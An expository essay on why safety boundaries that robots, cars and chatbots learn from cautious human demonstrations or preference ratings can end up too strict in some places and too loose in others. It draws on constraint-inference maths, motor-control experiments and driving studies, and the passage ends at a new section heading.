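# Why learning from cautious humans can produce miscalibrated AI boundaries

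## Learned boundaries and the two ways they can be wrong

When engineers cannot write down every rule for a warehouse robot, a car or a chatbot, they often train it to stay within limits inferred from people. They can record what competent people do, or collect people's judgments of what a machine has done. But people tend to stop well short of the point where harm begins, and they have many reasons besides harm for not doing something. A system that treats the limits of human behaviour as the limits of what is permissible can therefore set its own limits in the wrong place.

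A robot carries boxes in a storeroom. For a week, a worker steers it by remote control past a tall shelf and never brings it closer than 40 centimetres. A pass at 15 centimetres would be safe, because the shelf is solid and the robot holds its course to within 5 centimetres. But the robot learns from recordings of the week's trips to keep 40 centimetres away. When somebody later parks a trolley in the aisle, leaving only enough room to pass 30 centimetres from the shelf, the robot stops and waits. The floor drops away at a loading dock at the far end of the aisle. The worker never had a delivery there, so the recordings contain no example of anyone turning back from the edge, and the robot has learned no limit there.

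### The constrained problem

The vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position and speed and the place of the shelf. An *action* is what the robot does next. The *reward* is a number for how well an action or outcome serves the task, leaving safety aside, and a *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. A *constraint* is a limit that the policy must respect however much reward it could gain by breaking it. The worker is the *demonstrator* and the system that learns from the recordings is the *learner*. Stripped of refinements, the problem that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* is:

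$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ the reward and $c$ the constraint cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The policy should maximize its average reward while keeping its average cost at or below the limit $\epsilon$. If the limit is zero, the constraint is hard, and every action that carries a cost is forbidden. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) consider only hard constraints because, they argue, safety limits are often hard. If the limit is above zero, the constraint is soft, and the robot may take actions that carry a cost if it does so rarely enough to keep the average within the limit.

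A large penalty in the reward would also keep the robot off the shelf, but a penalty and a constraint can lead to different behaviour in a new setting. Liu and colleagues show this with two routes. The short one earns 10, the detour earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the detour. A ban on the short route explains this, and so does a penalty of, say, 1.2. In another building, the detour earns only 8.6. A learner with the ban still takes it, but a learner with the penalty takes the short route, which earns 8.8 after the penalty. The penalty is too weak if the demonstrator avoided the short route because it was dangerous, and the ban is too strict if the demonstrator merely disliked that route.

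Three further terms describe where a limit lies. The *failure set* contains the states that count as actual failure. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car in a forest, where failure means having hit a tree. A car racing towards a trunk one metre away has not failed yet, but no steering will save it, so a sound limit has to lie somewhat outside the failure set. The *boundary* is the line the learner draws between what it will and will not do, either explicitly, as a stored distance, or only through its behaviour. The *safety margin* is the distance a person keeps from the point where failure would begin. Some of the worker's 40 centimetres allows for the robot's wobble, and the rest comes from the worker's own caution.

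*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system close to the storeroom robot, which infers from video how much clearance a vehicle keeps from an obstacle. The paper's error analysis assumes that the learned clearance equals a distance that occurs at some moment in the demonstrations. In simulation, the method recovered the clearance to within 1.1 centimetres. The paper also reports 1,000 trials of a rival method, which copies the motion of tracked points. The rival's paths respected the learned clearance in only 18.4 per cent of trials, but passed a check against the real obstacle in 99.7 per cent. So in at least 81 per cent of trials, the vehicle came closer than the learned clearance and still avoided the obstacle. The first method had learned the demonstrated clearance correctly, but the demonstrations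 kept more room than the obstacle required. Because these demonstrations were simulated, the gap does not measure how cautious people are.

### Too tight and too loose

A boundary is *too tight* where it forbids acceptable actions and *too loose* where it permits unacceptable ones. A *miscalibrated* boundary is either of these, or each in different places. (The word has nothing to do here with the accuracy of stated probabilities.) The storeroom robot fills all four cells of the comparison:

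| | The robot permits it | The robot forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable action | Correct: passing the shelf at 60 cm | Too tight: passing the shelf at 30 cm |
| Unacceptable action | Too loose: rolling over the dock edge | Correct: driving into the shelf |

The two errors concern different actions, so one learner can easily make both. An engineer cannot fix both by making the robot more or less cautious overall. A smaller clearance would let the robot use the aisle but would leave the dock edge as open to it as before.

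Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, found that one method can err in both directions. They tested an existing technique, ICSDICE, on two simulated walking machines, each with a hidden rule against positions below −3.0 on a line. ICSDICE put the limit at −1.23 for the first machine, which forbids 1.77 units of permitted positions, and at −3.99 for the second, which allows 0.99 units of forbidden ones. Their own method put the limits at −2.98 and −2.05, nearly exact for the first machine but too strict for the second. They link the larger error to demonstrations that fit the method's assumption of optimal behaviour less well. The demonstrators were expert programs, so these errors came from the learning method rather than human caution, and errors like them would remain even if no demonstrator were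 cautious.

Averaging hides these differences. The mean of −1.23 and −3.99 is −2.61, which suggests a slightly cautious technique but describes neither result. Counting mistakes without regard to direction has the same problem. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, distinguish false positives (safe states that the learner marks unsafe) from false negatives (the reverse), but the accuracy they report combines the two. With randomly chosen demonstrations, their baseline classified 97.9, 99.1 and 94.9 per cent of 2,500 sampled states correctly for three obstacle shapes. These scores are high, but the methods they compared differed mainly near the obstacles' edges, which is where a robot needs its boundary. On a storeroom floor of 100 square metres, wrongly forbidding a strip 4 metres long and 25 centimetres wide lowers accuracy by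 one percentage point. On a floor twice the size, the same strip lowers accuracy by only half a point, although it blocks the aisle just as much.

Counting only violations has the opposite problem. In one of Zhang and colleagues' mazes, an imitation method broke the hidden rule in 0.1 per cent of time steps but reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points. It would have ranked first on violation rate alone, whether excess caution or incompetence held it back.

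The right distance also depends on what is nearby. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, built 625 simulated kitchen scenarios in matched groups where only the obstacle changes, so that a baby, a vase or a bin stands in the same spot. A robot should slow down and leave more room for the baby, but doing so for the bin would waste time. They tested both policies that plan through a vision-language model and vision-language-action models, which output the robot's movements directly. No kind of policy made the adjustment consistently. Their summary index runs from −1 to 1, and they point out that a score near zero can come from correct and reversed responses cancelling each other. They did not test whether cautious people had shaped the robot's motion, but the same measurement problem applies to boundaries learned from cautious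 people.

### Three routes from people to boundaries

*Constraint inference* uses a reward supplied by the engineer to identify rewarding actions that a demonstrator declined, and infers from them what is forbidden. Anwar and colleagues illustrate it with an example involving two bridges. A lion occupies the lower bridge, which is on the quicker route, so the expert takes the upper one. The learner's simulator contains no lion, but the learner can rule out the lower bridge from the detour alone, without knowing why the expert avoided it. The inference assumes that the expert cares only about the stated reward and obeying the hidden rule. Their model allows for random lapses, through a parameter that ranges from pure chance to perfect optimisation, but this doesn't cover a consistent preference for keeping well clear of hazards, which shifts every demonstration in the same direction.

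*Imitation learning* uses no reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the learner receives pairs of states and actions and adjusts itself until it reproduces the demonstrator's choices. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this as an ordinary regression problem. The trained policy contains no explicit rule, and its boundary is whatever it never does. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says the method assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the correct action follows directly from the data. Under that assumption, 40 centimetres is the right answer rather than one safe choice among several. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also explains that even a very faithful copy may fail in use if the demonstrations do not cover the states the machine later encounters.

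*Preference data* replace behaviour with verdicts. People compare two outputs, commonly two answers from a language model to the same prompt, and mark the better one. Each record, in the account of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), holds the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. A reward model then turns the verdicts into scores, usually by the Bradley–Terry formula. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

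$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Suppose raters choose a refusal over an answer three times in four. The refusal's reward must then be about 1.1 higher than the answer's, which is the natural log of the 3-to-1 odds. The gap is the same whether the raters thought the answer was harmful, disliked its tone or were short of time. The comparison also doesn't show whether the rejected answer was acceptable, because raters only rank outputs and don't mark a cutoff for acceptable ones.

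The formula assumes that people share one hidden scale of quality and report it with some noise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways this assumption fails. Preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Raters can also differ in what they prefer, and pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of preferences. If a refusal wins three votes in four, every rater may have leaned towards it, or three-quarters may have been sure it was better and the rest sure it was worse.

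### Why an action can be missing from the record

Demonstrations show what people did, but rarely what would have happened if they had acted differently. An action can be missing from them for four reasons. It may have been *dangerous*. It may have been *disliked*, as when a close pass is harmless but makes the worker nervous. It may have been *unfamiliar*, if the worker never found out how precisely the robot can steer. Or it may have been *unnecessary*, because the aisle is two metres wide and hugging the shelf gains nothing. Only danger justifies a ban. Dislike justifies a penalty that the robot can weigh against delivering the box, and unfamiliarity is a reason to run a test. If an action is missing because nobody needed it, its absence is not evidence that it is safe or dangerous. The dock edge went unmarked because no errand led there, so the demonstrations gave no evidence about the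 one truly dangerous move in the storeroom.

Some methods build this asymmetry in. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) treats the demonstrated states as safe, and the states that a reward-seeking policy visits as an unlabelled mixture of safe and unsafe. Sorting the mixture requires a further assumption, stated in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), that the expert and the learner's policy visit similar states outside the truly forbidden regions. A worker with fixed habits violates that assumption by avoiding safe places that the robot would use. Recording the same worker for longer does not help, because a thousand more passes at 40 centimetres still leave a pass at 15 centimetres unlabelled.

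Liu and colleagues call constraint inference ill-posed for a related reason, and draw three different sets of forbidden cells that each explain the same path. A common remedy is to prefer the smallest set of prohibitions that accounts for the behaviour. This is sensible, but it chooses among explanations that fit the evidence equally well, and it tends to leave out any real prohibition that never forced the demonstrator to take a worse path.

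A reference answer does not always show why a learned boundary is wrong. In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024) taught a robot arm to keep its distance from a person beside a table. With both a physical and a virtual arm, the robot learned to avoid a larger area than the formula they used as ground truth. They suggest that people prefer the robot to stay further away than the formula required. But the test was small, they gave the demonstrations themselves, and they did not test for that preference separately from learning errors. If they are right, the learned area is too restrictive only by the standard of the formula, and the formula needs correcting.

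## Why people stay well away from the limit

Ngui and colleagues suspected that people wanted more room around the robot arm than the formula required. That extra room is excessive only if it is more than a sensible person would keep anyway. Nobody moves exactly as intended, so a worker who tries to steer a robot right along the edge of a shelf will hit the shelf about half the time. In a review of movement research, Wolpert and Landy (2012) treat choosing a movement as a problem in statistical decision theory, which weights the loss from each possible outcome by its probability. The same approach gives a best margin for the storeroom.

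### The best margin for an unsteady hand

Suppose the worker aims to pass the shelf at a distance of $m$ centimetres, and the actual distance varies around that aim in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each centimetre of room costs 1 unit, because it lengthens the trip and uses up the aisle. A collision costs $C$ units. The average cost of a pass is then

$$L(m) = m + C\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

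Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$ is the probability that the error uses up the whole margin and the robot hits the shelf. Another centimetre always costs 1, but it buys less protection the further out the robot already is. The worker should add distance until the next centimetre buys protection worth exactly 1. Setting the derivative of $L$ to zero gives

$$\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) = \frac{\sigma}{C}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{C}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

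where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. (If a collision costs less than about 2.5 times $\sigma$, no margin is worth keeping.)

With a movement error of 10 centimetres and a collision cost of 1,000, the best margin is about 27 centimetres. A worker who treats the same collision as ten times worse keeps about 35. The first margin is rational, and the second includes 8 centimetres of extra aversion. But recordings contain distances without reasons, and workers can arrive at 35 centimetres in other ways:

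| Worker | Actual error | Error the worker assumes | Collision cost the worker assumes | Margin | Actual chance of collision per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right about both | 10 cm | 10 cm | 1,000 | 27 cm | 1 in 300 |
| Dreads collisions | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10,000 | 35 cm | 1 in 3,700 |
| Less steady, and knows it | 13.3 cm | 13.3 cm | 1,000 | 35 cm | 1 in 220 |
| Steadier than they think | 10 cm | 13.3 cm | 1,000 | 35 cm | 1 in 3,800 |

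A learner could identify the less steady worker, whose passes vary more, but it could not tell whether a worker keeps a wide margin out of dread of collisions or out of low confidence in their own steering. Nor could it rule out that a collision really costs 10,000, in which case 35 centimetres would be the right margin and 27 would be reckless. Inferring the cost from the margin is also sensitive to small errors, because a difference of 8 centimetres in the margin corresponds to a tenfold difference in the cost.

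Leaving some extra room makes sense even for a worker who doesn't dread a collision. If a collision really means a loss of 1,000 units, a margin 7.5 centimetres too wide adds about 4 units to the average loss per pass, while one 7.5 centimetres too narrow adds about 14. A worker who is unsure of their own steadiness is therefore better off erring on the wide side.

The learner's limit also depends on which distance it takes from the recordings. A worker who aims for 27 centimetres with an error of 10 will typically come within 2 or 3 centimetres of the shelf once in 100 passes. Using the average distance as the limit would forbid about half of the worker's passes, while using the closest pass would allow a distance the worker reached only by mistake.

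### How near people come to the best margin

Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy tested margins of this kind in an experiment that Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013) describe in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*. People reached quickly for a touch screen. A touch inside a green circle, 9 millimetres in radius, earned 100 points, and a touch inside a nearby red circle cost 100 or 500. The centre of the green circle was therefore not always the best aim. People had to shift away from the red circle by an amount that depended on the penalty, the distance between the circles and their own scatter. They did shift, and their winnings came to between 92.0 and 106.9 per cent of what the best aim should have earned. (A lucky run can beat the prediction.)

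Other experiments had similar results. In *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, adults' aim points followed the best ones almost one for one (slope 0.97). Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007) could not distinguish 13 of 16 people from an optimal planner when the reward shrank with every moment of delay (*Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*). In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, people moved their aim away from the penalty, as they should, while their uncertainty was changing.

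If people were always this good, anyone who knew a demonstrator's scatter could work out from a recorded margin how bad failure really was. But high winnings are weak evidence of what people know. Zhang, Daw and Maloney simulated a person who was badly wrong about their own errors, believing that their touches spread evenly over a disc instead of clustering around the aim. This person would still have earned 97.0 per cent of the maximum in the circle experiment, because the mistaken belief moves the aim by less than a millimetre on average. *Dissecting Bayes* (2024) reaches a similar result for a person who misjudges the probabilities.

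Zhang, Daw and Maloney asked about the errors more directly. They trained people to hit targets at speed, then showed them pairs of shapes and asked which would be easier to hit. Everyone's touches scattered more vertically than horizontally, typically by a factor of 1.44, yet almost everyone chose as if the scatter were equal in both directions. Of the 18 people in the first experiment, 10 chose as if they had a roughly correct idea of how large their scatter was. The other 8 in effect picked the shape with the larger area, which amounts to assuming a variance more than four times the true one. If a worker beside the shelf made the same mistake and doubled the assumed error from 10 to 20 centimetres, the margin that seemed best to them would be 49 centimetres instead of 27. This is an extrapolation, since choosing between shapes is a different task from keeping clear of one, but it shows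 how a large surplus could arise without any fear of collision.

The circle task is also more forgiving than many hazards, such as the edge of a loading dock. Ota, Shinya and colleagues (2019) tested a payoff more like that edge in *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*. People made a quick reach on a tablet towards a line 30 centimetres away. They earned more points the closer they came to the line, up to 100, but nothing if they went past it. Some people consistently aimed too close and others too far back. By the second day, after hundreds of reaches with feedback on each, their aims still missed the best distance by an average of 3 to 4 millimetres.

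These personal biases were stable. Someone who aimed too far back on the first day generally did so on the second. To test whether poor memory was the cause, Ota and colleagues showed half of the 21 participants a picture of their last 50 endpoints after every block, but it made no detectable difference. Even with a near-perfect picture of their errors, participants did not aim where they would earn the most. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* reports the same kind of failure in the timing of movements when the payoff is asymmetric. An engineer who trains a learner on recordings of one demonstrator may therefore capture a personal bias in either direction, and more recordings of the same person will not average it out.

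### Caution depends on the task

Attitudes to risk add to these errors. In *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2010), six people steered a virtual ball to a target line while random forces pushed it sideways. They lost points for missing the centre of the line and for every correction. Under this scoring, someone who cares only about the average number of points lost should correct a given deviation equally firmly whether the random forces are weak or strong. Five of the six corrected more firmly under strong forces when the penalty for corrections was low, and four did when it was high. Those who did were risk-averse, in that they made extra effort to make a bad result less likely.

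A year later the same three researchers found mostly the opposite. In *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off* (2011), people could either accept a fixed effort, holding a hand against a spring at 10 centimetres, or gamble on hitting a small target, where a hit meant less effort and a miss meant more. Of 14 people, nine were risk-seeking and took gambles that required more effort on average, three were neutral and two were risk-averse. *Threat affects risk preferences in movement decision making* (O'Brien and Ahmed, 2015) describes an earlier experiment in which people moved a cursor towards the edge of a virtual cliff for points. On average, they also took too much risk, going nearer to the edge than a risk-neutral planner would.

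In all of these tasks, failure meant only lost points or wasted effort. To test the effect of physical danger, O'Brien and Ahmed had 20 people choose between safer and riskier targets, first at ground level and then on a platform 0.8 metres high. A harness would have caught anyone who fell, but it hung slack and nobody could test it beforehand. Height changed people's choices in different directions, although the researchers had expected it to make everyone more cautious. The clearest sign of caution came in the leaning task, where participants gave more weight to small probabilities when they stood on the platform. In studies of doorways, the effect of danger was more consistent. According to *Perceiving action boundaries for overhead reaching in a height-related situation* (2021), infants, younger adults and older adults all judged more conservatively when a mistake meant falling than when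 it meant getting stuck.

People also leave a smaller margin when the reward is larger. In *Cortical-limbic circuit dynamics of approach-avoidance conflict in humans* (2026), 191 people collected dots along a corridor with a ghost at the far end. On average, they took 3.83 of the 5 dots and turned back with about 17 per cent of the corridor to spare, but they went closer when the last dot was large. The storeroom formula predicts this. If leaving each centimetre of room loses 2 units instead of 1, the best margin falls from 27 to about 24 centimetres. A learner that stores the distance a worker keeps in a quiet week therefore stores a larger margin than the same worker would keep in a busy one.

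Familiarity can have a similar effect. *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* (2025) reports that people walked farther out along a virtual plank over repeated trials, and links this to a fading emotional response. A demonstrator may therefore keep a smaller margin on the tenth day than on the first, even though the drop is just as deep.

Engineers therefore cannot correct for human caution by subtracting a fixed percentage from the demonstrated distance, because no single percentage would suit both the ball task and the cliff task. Most demonstrators also lack the frequent failures and immediate feedback that people get in the laboratory. Someone who steers a robot for a living may go years without a collision, and so has little chance to find out how much of their margin was necessary.

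### Drivers and passengers

Drivers can learn to follow too closely because they rarely crash when they do. They usually think of their margin as a time gap, the distance to the car ahead divided by their speed. If two cars are travelling at 55 miles per hour, about 25 metres a second, and can brake equally hard, the follower's time gap must be at least as long as their reaction time to avoid a collision when the leader brakes fully. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and follows at 1 second would be about 12 metres short of the distance they need. But leaders rarely brake that hard, so the driver arrives safely day after day. Leaving more room would be an inconvenience on every trip, and following too closely may never cause a crash. A car trained on a thousand such trips would learn a boundary that is too loose, even though none of the demonstrations included a failure.

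Drivers also exceed formal limits. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) asked people to drive on a simulated highway with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour as they would in their own car. Their system placed each driver on a scale of aggressiveness, and average speeds rose from 54.5 miles per hour at the cautious end to 78.6 at the aggressive end.

So a car that copies its owner might be less cautious than the law allows. It might also be less cautious than the owner likes. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this with 15 students in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*. Each student drove a 9.6-mile simulated route containing 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car. At a later session they sat as passengers through six of the tasks, which the researchers sorted into four groups. The cars drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, the participant's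 own and another student's.

None of the participants knew that their own driving was among the styles. People in a pilot study had recognised their own struggles with the steering and brakes, so the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out the sideways wobble on the expressway. To compare the styles, the researchers combined measurements such as following distance, braking distance and turning speed into a single defensiveness score.

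Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the preferred styles were more defensive than the participants' own (*p* = .0121). The evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests, because the test counted each person's four tasks, and any tied favourites, as separate data points (about 60 in all), although points from the same person are not independent. When each task was tested separately, the difference was significant for only two of the four. One was changing lanes while another car approached fast, and the other was stopping at a light and then turning left.

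In another task, which involved changing lanes and merging back, the result was the opposite. Several participants had driven more cautiously than any of the other cars on offer, but then chose the defensive car, which was bolder than they had been. One of them, while riding in a replay of their own driving, complained that the car left more room than they would have. If the passenger's preference is the standard, a car that copied these students would have been too bold in two situations and too cautious in a third.

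The students did like the style they believed was theirs. The defensiveness of the style they thought was their own correlated .86 with that of the style they preferred, but only .40 with that of their actual driving. Depending on the task, 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify their own style. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive. But the correlation fits just as well with the possibility that students may have assumed whichever ride they enjoyed was in their own style, since each student gave both ratings in the same interview.

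The limited choice of driving styles also weakens the finding. In the two tasks with significant results, the defensive car was more cautious than nearly all the participants. Someone who wanted only slightly more room than they usually left had no such option, and might have picked the defensive car as the closest match. The study therefore gives some evidence for the direction of the preference but very little for its size. Most of the participants were also between 18 and 24, and the simulator did not move, which may have dulled their sense of speed.

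Later studies improve on some of these points. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021) summarises a survey that asked 352 people about their own driving and how a self-driving car should behave. Most wanted the car to drive less aggressively than they did, though those who trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted it to drive the way they did. The sample is much larger, but nobody measured how the respondents actually drove. The result is also hard to reconcile with Basu and colleagues' finding that their students preferred the driving style they believed was their own. One possible explanation is that the survey picked up distrust of machines, which matters less once a person has experienced the ride.

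Schrum and colleagues tested 24 participants, half of them from the general public, in a simulator that moves like a real car. Their system imitated each person's driving, then produced a more cautious and a more aggressive version of it. More than a quarter of the participants preferred the cautious version, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. Conscientious people tended to rate the cautious version higher. People who described themselves as fast drivers rated the aggressive version higher, contrary to earlier reports that aggressive drivers want a calmer car.

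Turning this system's aggressiveness up or down changed speed, lane changes and the time gap when changing lanes, but had no significant effect on the closest distance to the car ahead. A person who preferred the cautious car may have liked its pace without wanting more room when the two cars were closest, so a preference for a driving style is weak evidence of how much safety margin someone wants.

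The three studies support the claim that many people, though not all and not in every situation, accept less room as drivers than they would choose as passengers. Control is probably part of the reason, since Basu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when somebody else was driving. In her dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu learned how people want to be driven by having them compare pairs of trajectories, and no longer relied on demonstrations.

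### People act differently when they teach

So far the demonstrators have simply been doing a job. Many people who record demonstrations know that a machine will learn from them, and that knowledge can change what they do. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled the difference. A person who is only doing a task picks a path $j$ because it earns a good reward. A person who is showing the task picks a path that would lead an observer to infer the right reward $R$:

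$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

$P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j)$ is the observer's belief in $R$ after seeing the path $j$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher favors informative paths.

Suppose a metal grating in the storeroom floor is safe to cross. On ordinary trips the worker crosses it one time in five, and would cross it one time in fifty if it were dangerous. An observer who starts with even odds will think the grating 91 per cent likely to be safe after seeing the worker cross it, and 45 per cent likely after seeing the worker go around it. With $\alpha = 1$, a worker who is teaching should therefore cross the grating on about two trips in three.

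Ho and colleagues found that people behave roughly like this. In their first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the others earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. The people teaching a partner were more likely to take the path that revealed their goal early. They took it an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

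The second experiment is closer to the problem of learning boundaries. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or cost points, and their appearance didn't show which. People who were only doing the task took the short route to the goal. People who were teaching went out of their way to cross several kinds of safe tile, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and even circled back and forth between safe colours. A standard algorithm for inferring rewards from behaviour learned better from the teachers' paths, although it was designed on the assumption that the demonstrator is not teaching. Teaching therefore provides some of the information that ordinary work leaves out, because teachers demonstrate safe actions that the task doesn't require.

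People may also exaggerate distances when they are teaching. Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out in *Communication in Action* (2020) that a person who shows a child how to tie a shoe slows down and exaggerates the important movements. Someone who wants a robot to notice the shelf might likewise swing wide around it, and a robot that took this literally would learn the exaggerated clearance as the limit. The tile experiment cannot show whether people do this, because each tile was either safe or dangerous, with no edge to keep away from.

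A learner should also draw different conclusions from the same path depending on why the demonstrator took it. If the worker on an ordinary trip goes around the grating, the probability that it is dangerous rises only from 50 to 55 per cent. If a teacher who follows the formula goes around it, the probability should rise to about 72 per cent, because a teacher would probably have crossed a safe grating to show that it was safe. Methods that infer rewards from behaviour typically assume that every demonstrator is only doing the task.

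## How constraint inference turns avoidance into prohibition

Constraint inference makes that assumption too. It also assumes that the demonstrator cares only about the stated reward and the hidden rules, so only chance or a rule can explain why a worker passes up a rewarding action. Chance becomes a less plausible explanation with every trip on which the worker does so.

### Why banning unused routes improves the fit

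Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation, which Anwar and colleagues and others later built on. Their model describes a person who usually does what pays best but sometimes doesn't. If $C$ is the set of bans, the probability of a whole path $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \begin{cases} e^{R(\xi)}/Z(C) & \text{if } C \text{ allows } \xi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

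Here $R(\xi)$ is the path's total reward, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over every path that $C$ allows. Dividing by $Z(C)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) starts from the same exponential model.

The learner looks for the bans that make the recorded trips most probable. It never bans a path that somebody took, because that would give the recordings a probability of zero. Banning a path that nobody took removes a term from the denominator, $Z(C)$, which makes every recorded trip more probable. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may choose any set of bans, it will always ban every combination of state and action that is missing from the demonstrations.

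Suppose four equally good routes lead across the storeroom, and the worker takes the same one ten times. If all four routes are open, the probability of those ten trips is $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million. Banning one of the other routes raises it to 1 in 59,049, and banning a second raises it to 1 in 1,024. Banning all three raises it to 1, which fits the recordings perfectly even though nothing was wrong with any of the routes.

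The one-in-a-million figure comes from multiplying ten separate probabilities, which treats each trip as a fresh choice. But a worker who picked a route on Monday and stuck to it chose only once. Without the bans, the ten trips then had a probability of 1/4, so the bans make them only four times more likely. Suppose the engineer had given the three bans a prior, meaning a probability assigned before seeing any trips, of 1 in 1,000. Ten independent choices would raise that to 99.9 per cent, while one choice repeated ten times would raise it to only 0.4 per cent. Scobee and Sastry's own prior treats every set of bans as equally likely, so it doesn't count against these bans in either case.

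### When to stop adding bans

Banning something absent from the recorded paths never lowers their likelihood, so the search needs a separate stopping rule. Scobee and Sastry add bans one at a time, each covering a single state, action or feature of the environment. In each round, the learner picks the ban that removes the most probability from unused paths, and it stops when another ban would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of paths is from the recorded one.

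If the model predicts that a share $p$ of trips will pass through a spot that no recorded trip used, banning that spot improves the fit by $-\ln(1-p)$. Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1, so the learner bans an unused spot only if the model predicts that more than about 9.5 per cent of trips will go there.

This rule does not depend on how dangerous the spot is, so it can err in both directions. In the example, each unused route carries 25 per cent of the expected trips, and the share rises to 33 and then 50 per cent as the others close, so all three bans pass the threshold. One recorded trip would have closed the same routes as ten, because the measure depends on the proportions of trips, not their number. Scobee and Sastry found fewer false bans when they had more demonstrations, but their simulated agents varied their routes at random. A worker who always takes the same route produces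 the same proportions however long the recording runs.

The learner leaves the dock edge open for the opposite reason. Suppose a trip over the edge earns 5 units less than an ordinary trip, because it leads nowhere useful. In a choice between the two, the model predicts that fewer than 1 per cent of trips will go over the edge, so the absence of such trips is unsurprising. The learner would still leave the edge open after a thousand trips. Scobee and Sastry saw this in a grid where agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. Even from 100 demonstrations, their method did not find one of the hidden rules, a ban on diagonal moves up and to the left, because an agent heading for that goal would rarely make such a move anyway.

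The false inference is stronger when the worker gives up reward to be cautious. If two routes are open and offer equal reward, the probability of avoiding a given route on all ten trips is 1 in 1,024. If the avoided route offers 2 more units of reward, the probability falls to 1 in 1.7 billion, which makes the case for a ban far stronger. A nervous worker who gives up a lot of reward to avoid a harmless shelf therefore looks like someone obeying a strict rule.

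Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The learner had first inferred a reward from walks through the empty space. This is a useful precaution because the reward then accounts for people's usual habits, but it can't account for the extra room they leave only when there is an obstacle. The method divided the floor into one-foot squares and correctly found an obstacle in the middle. It missed some of the obstacle's squares, although its bans made those squares unlikely to be visited, and it banned three squares that should have been left open. A lower threshold would have caught more of the obstacle but risked more false bans. With so few walkers, nobody can tell whether the three false bans reflect caution or chance.

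*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the smallest set of prohibitions as the field's usual goal, and this preference can also limit the bans. Liu and colleagues describe a version of the objective that includes it by penalizing each ban. In the four-route example, each ban initially removes a quarter of the probability. A penalty above one quarter per ban leaves all the routes open, and a lower penalty closes all three unused routes. The outcome is the same whether those routes are deadly or merely unfamiliar. Outside knowledge, such as a library of plausible hazards calculated from how the system moves, can separate those cases.

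All of these versions also fail to learn a rule if even one demonstration breaks it. After a single careless pass close to the shelf, the learner permanently treats that space as allowed.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

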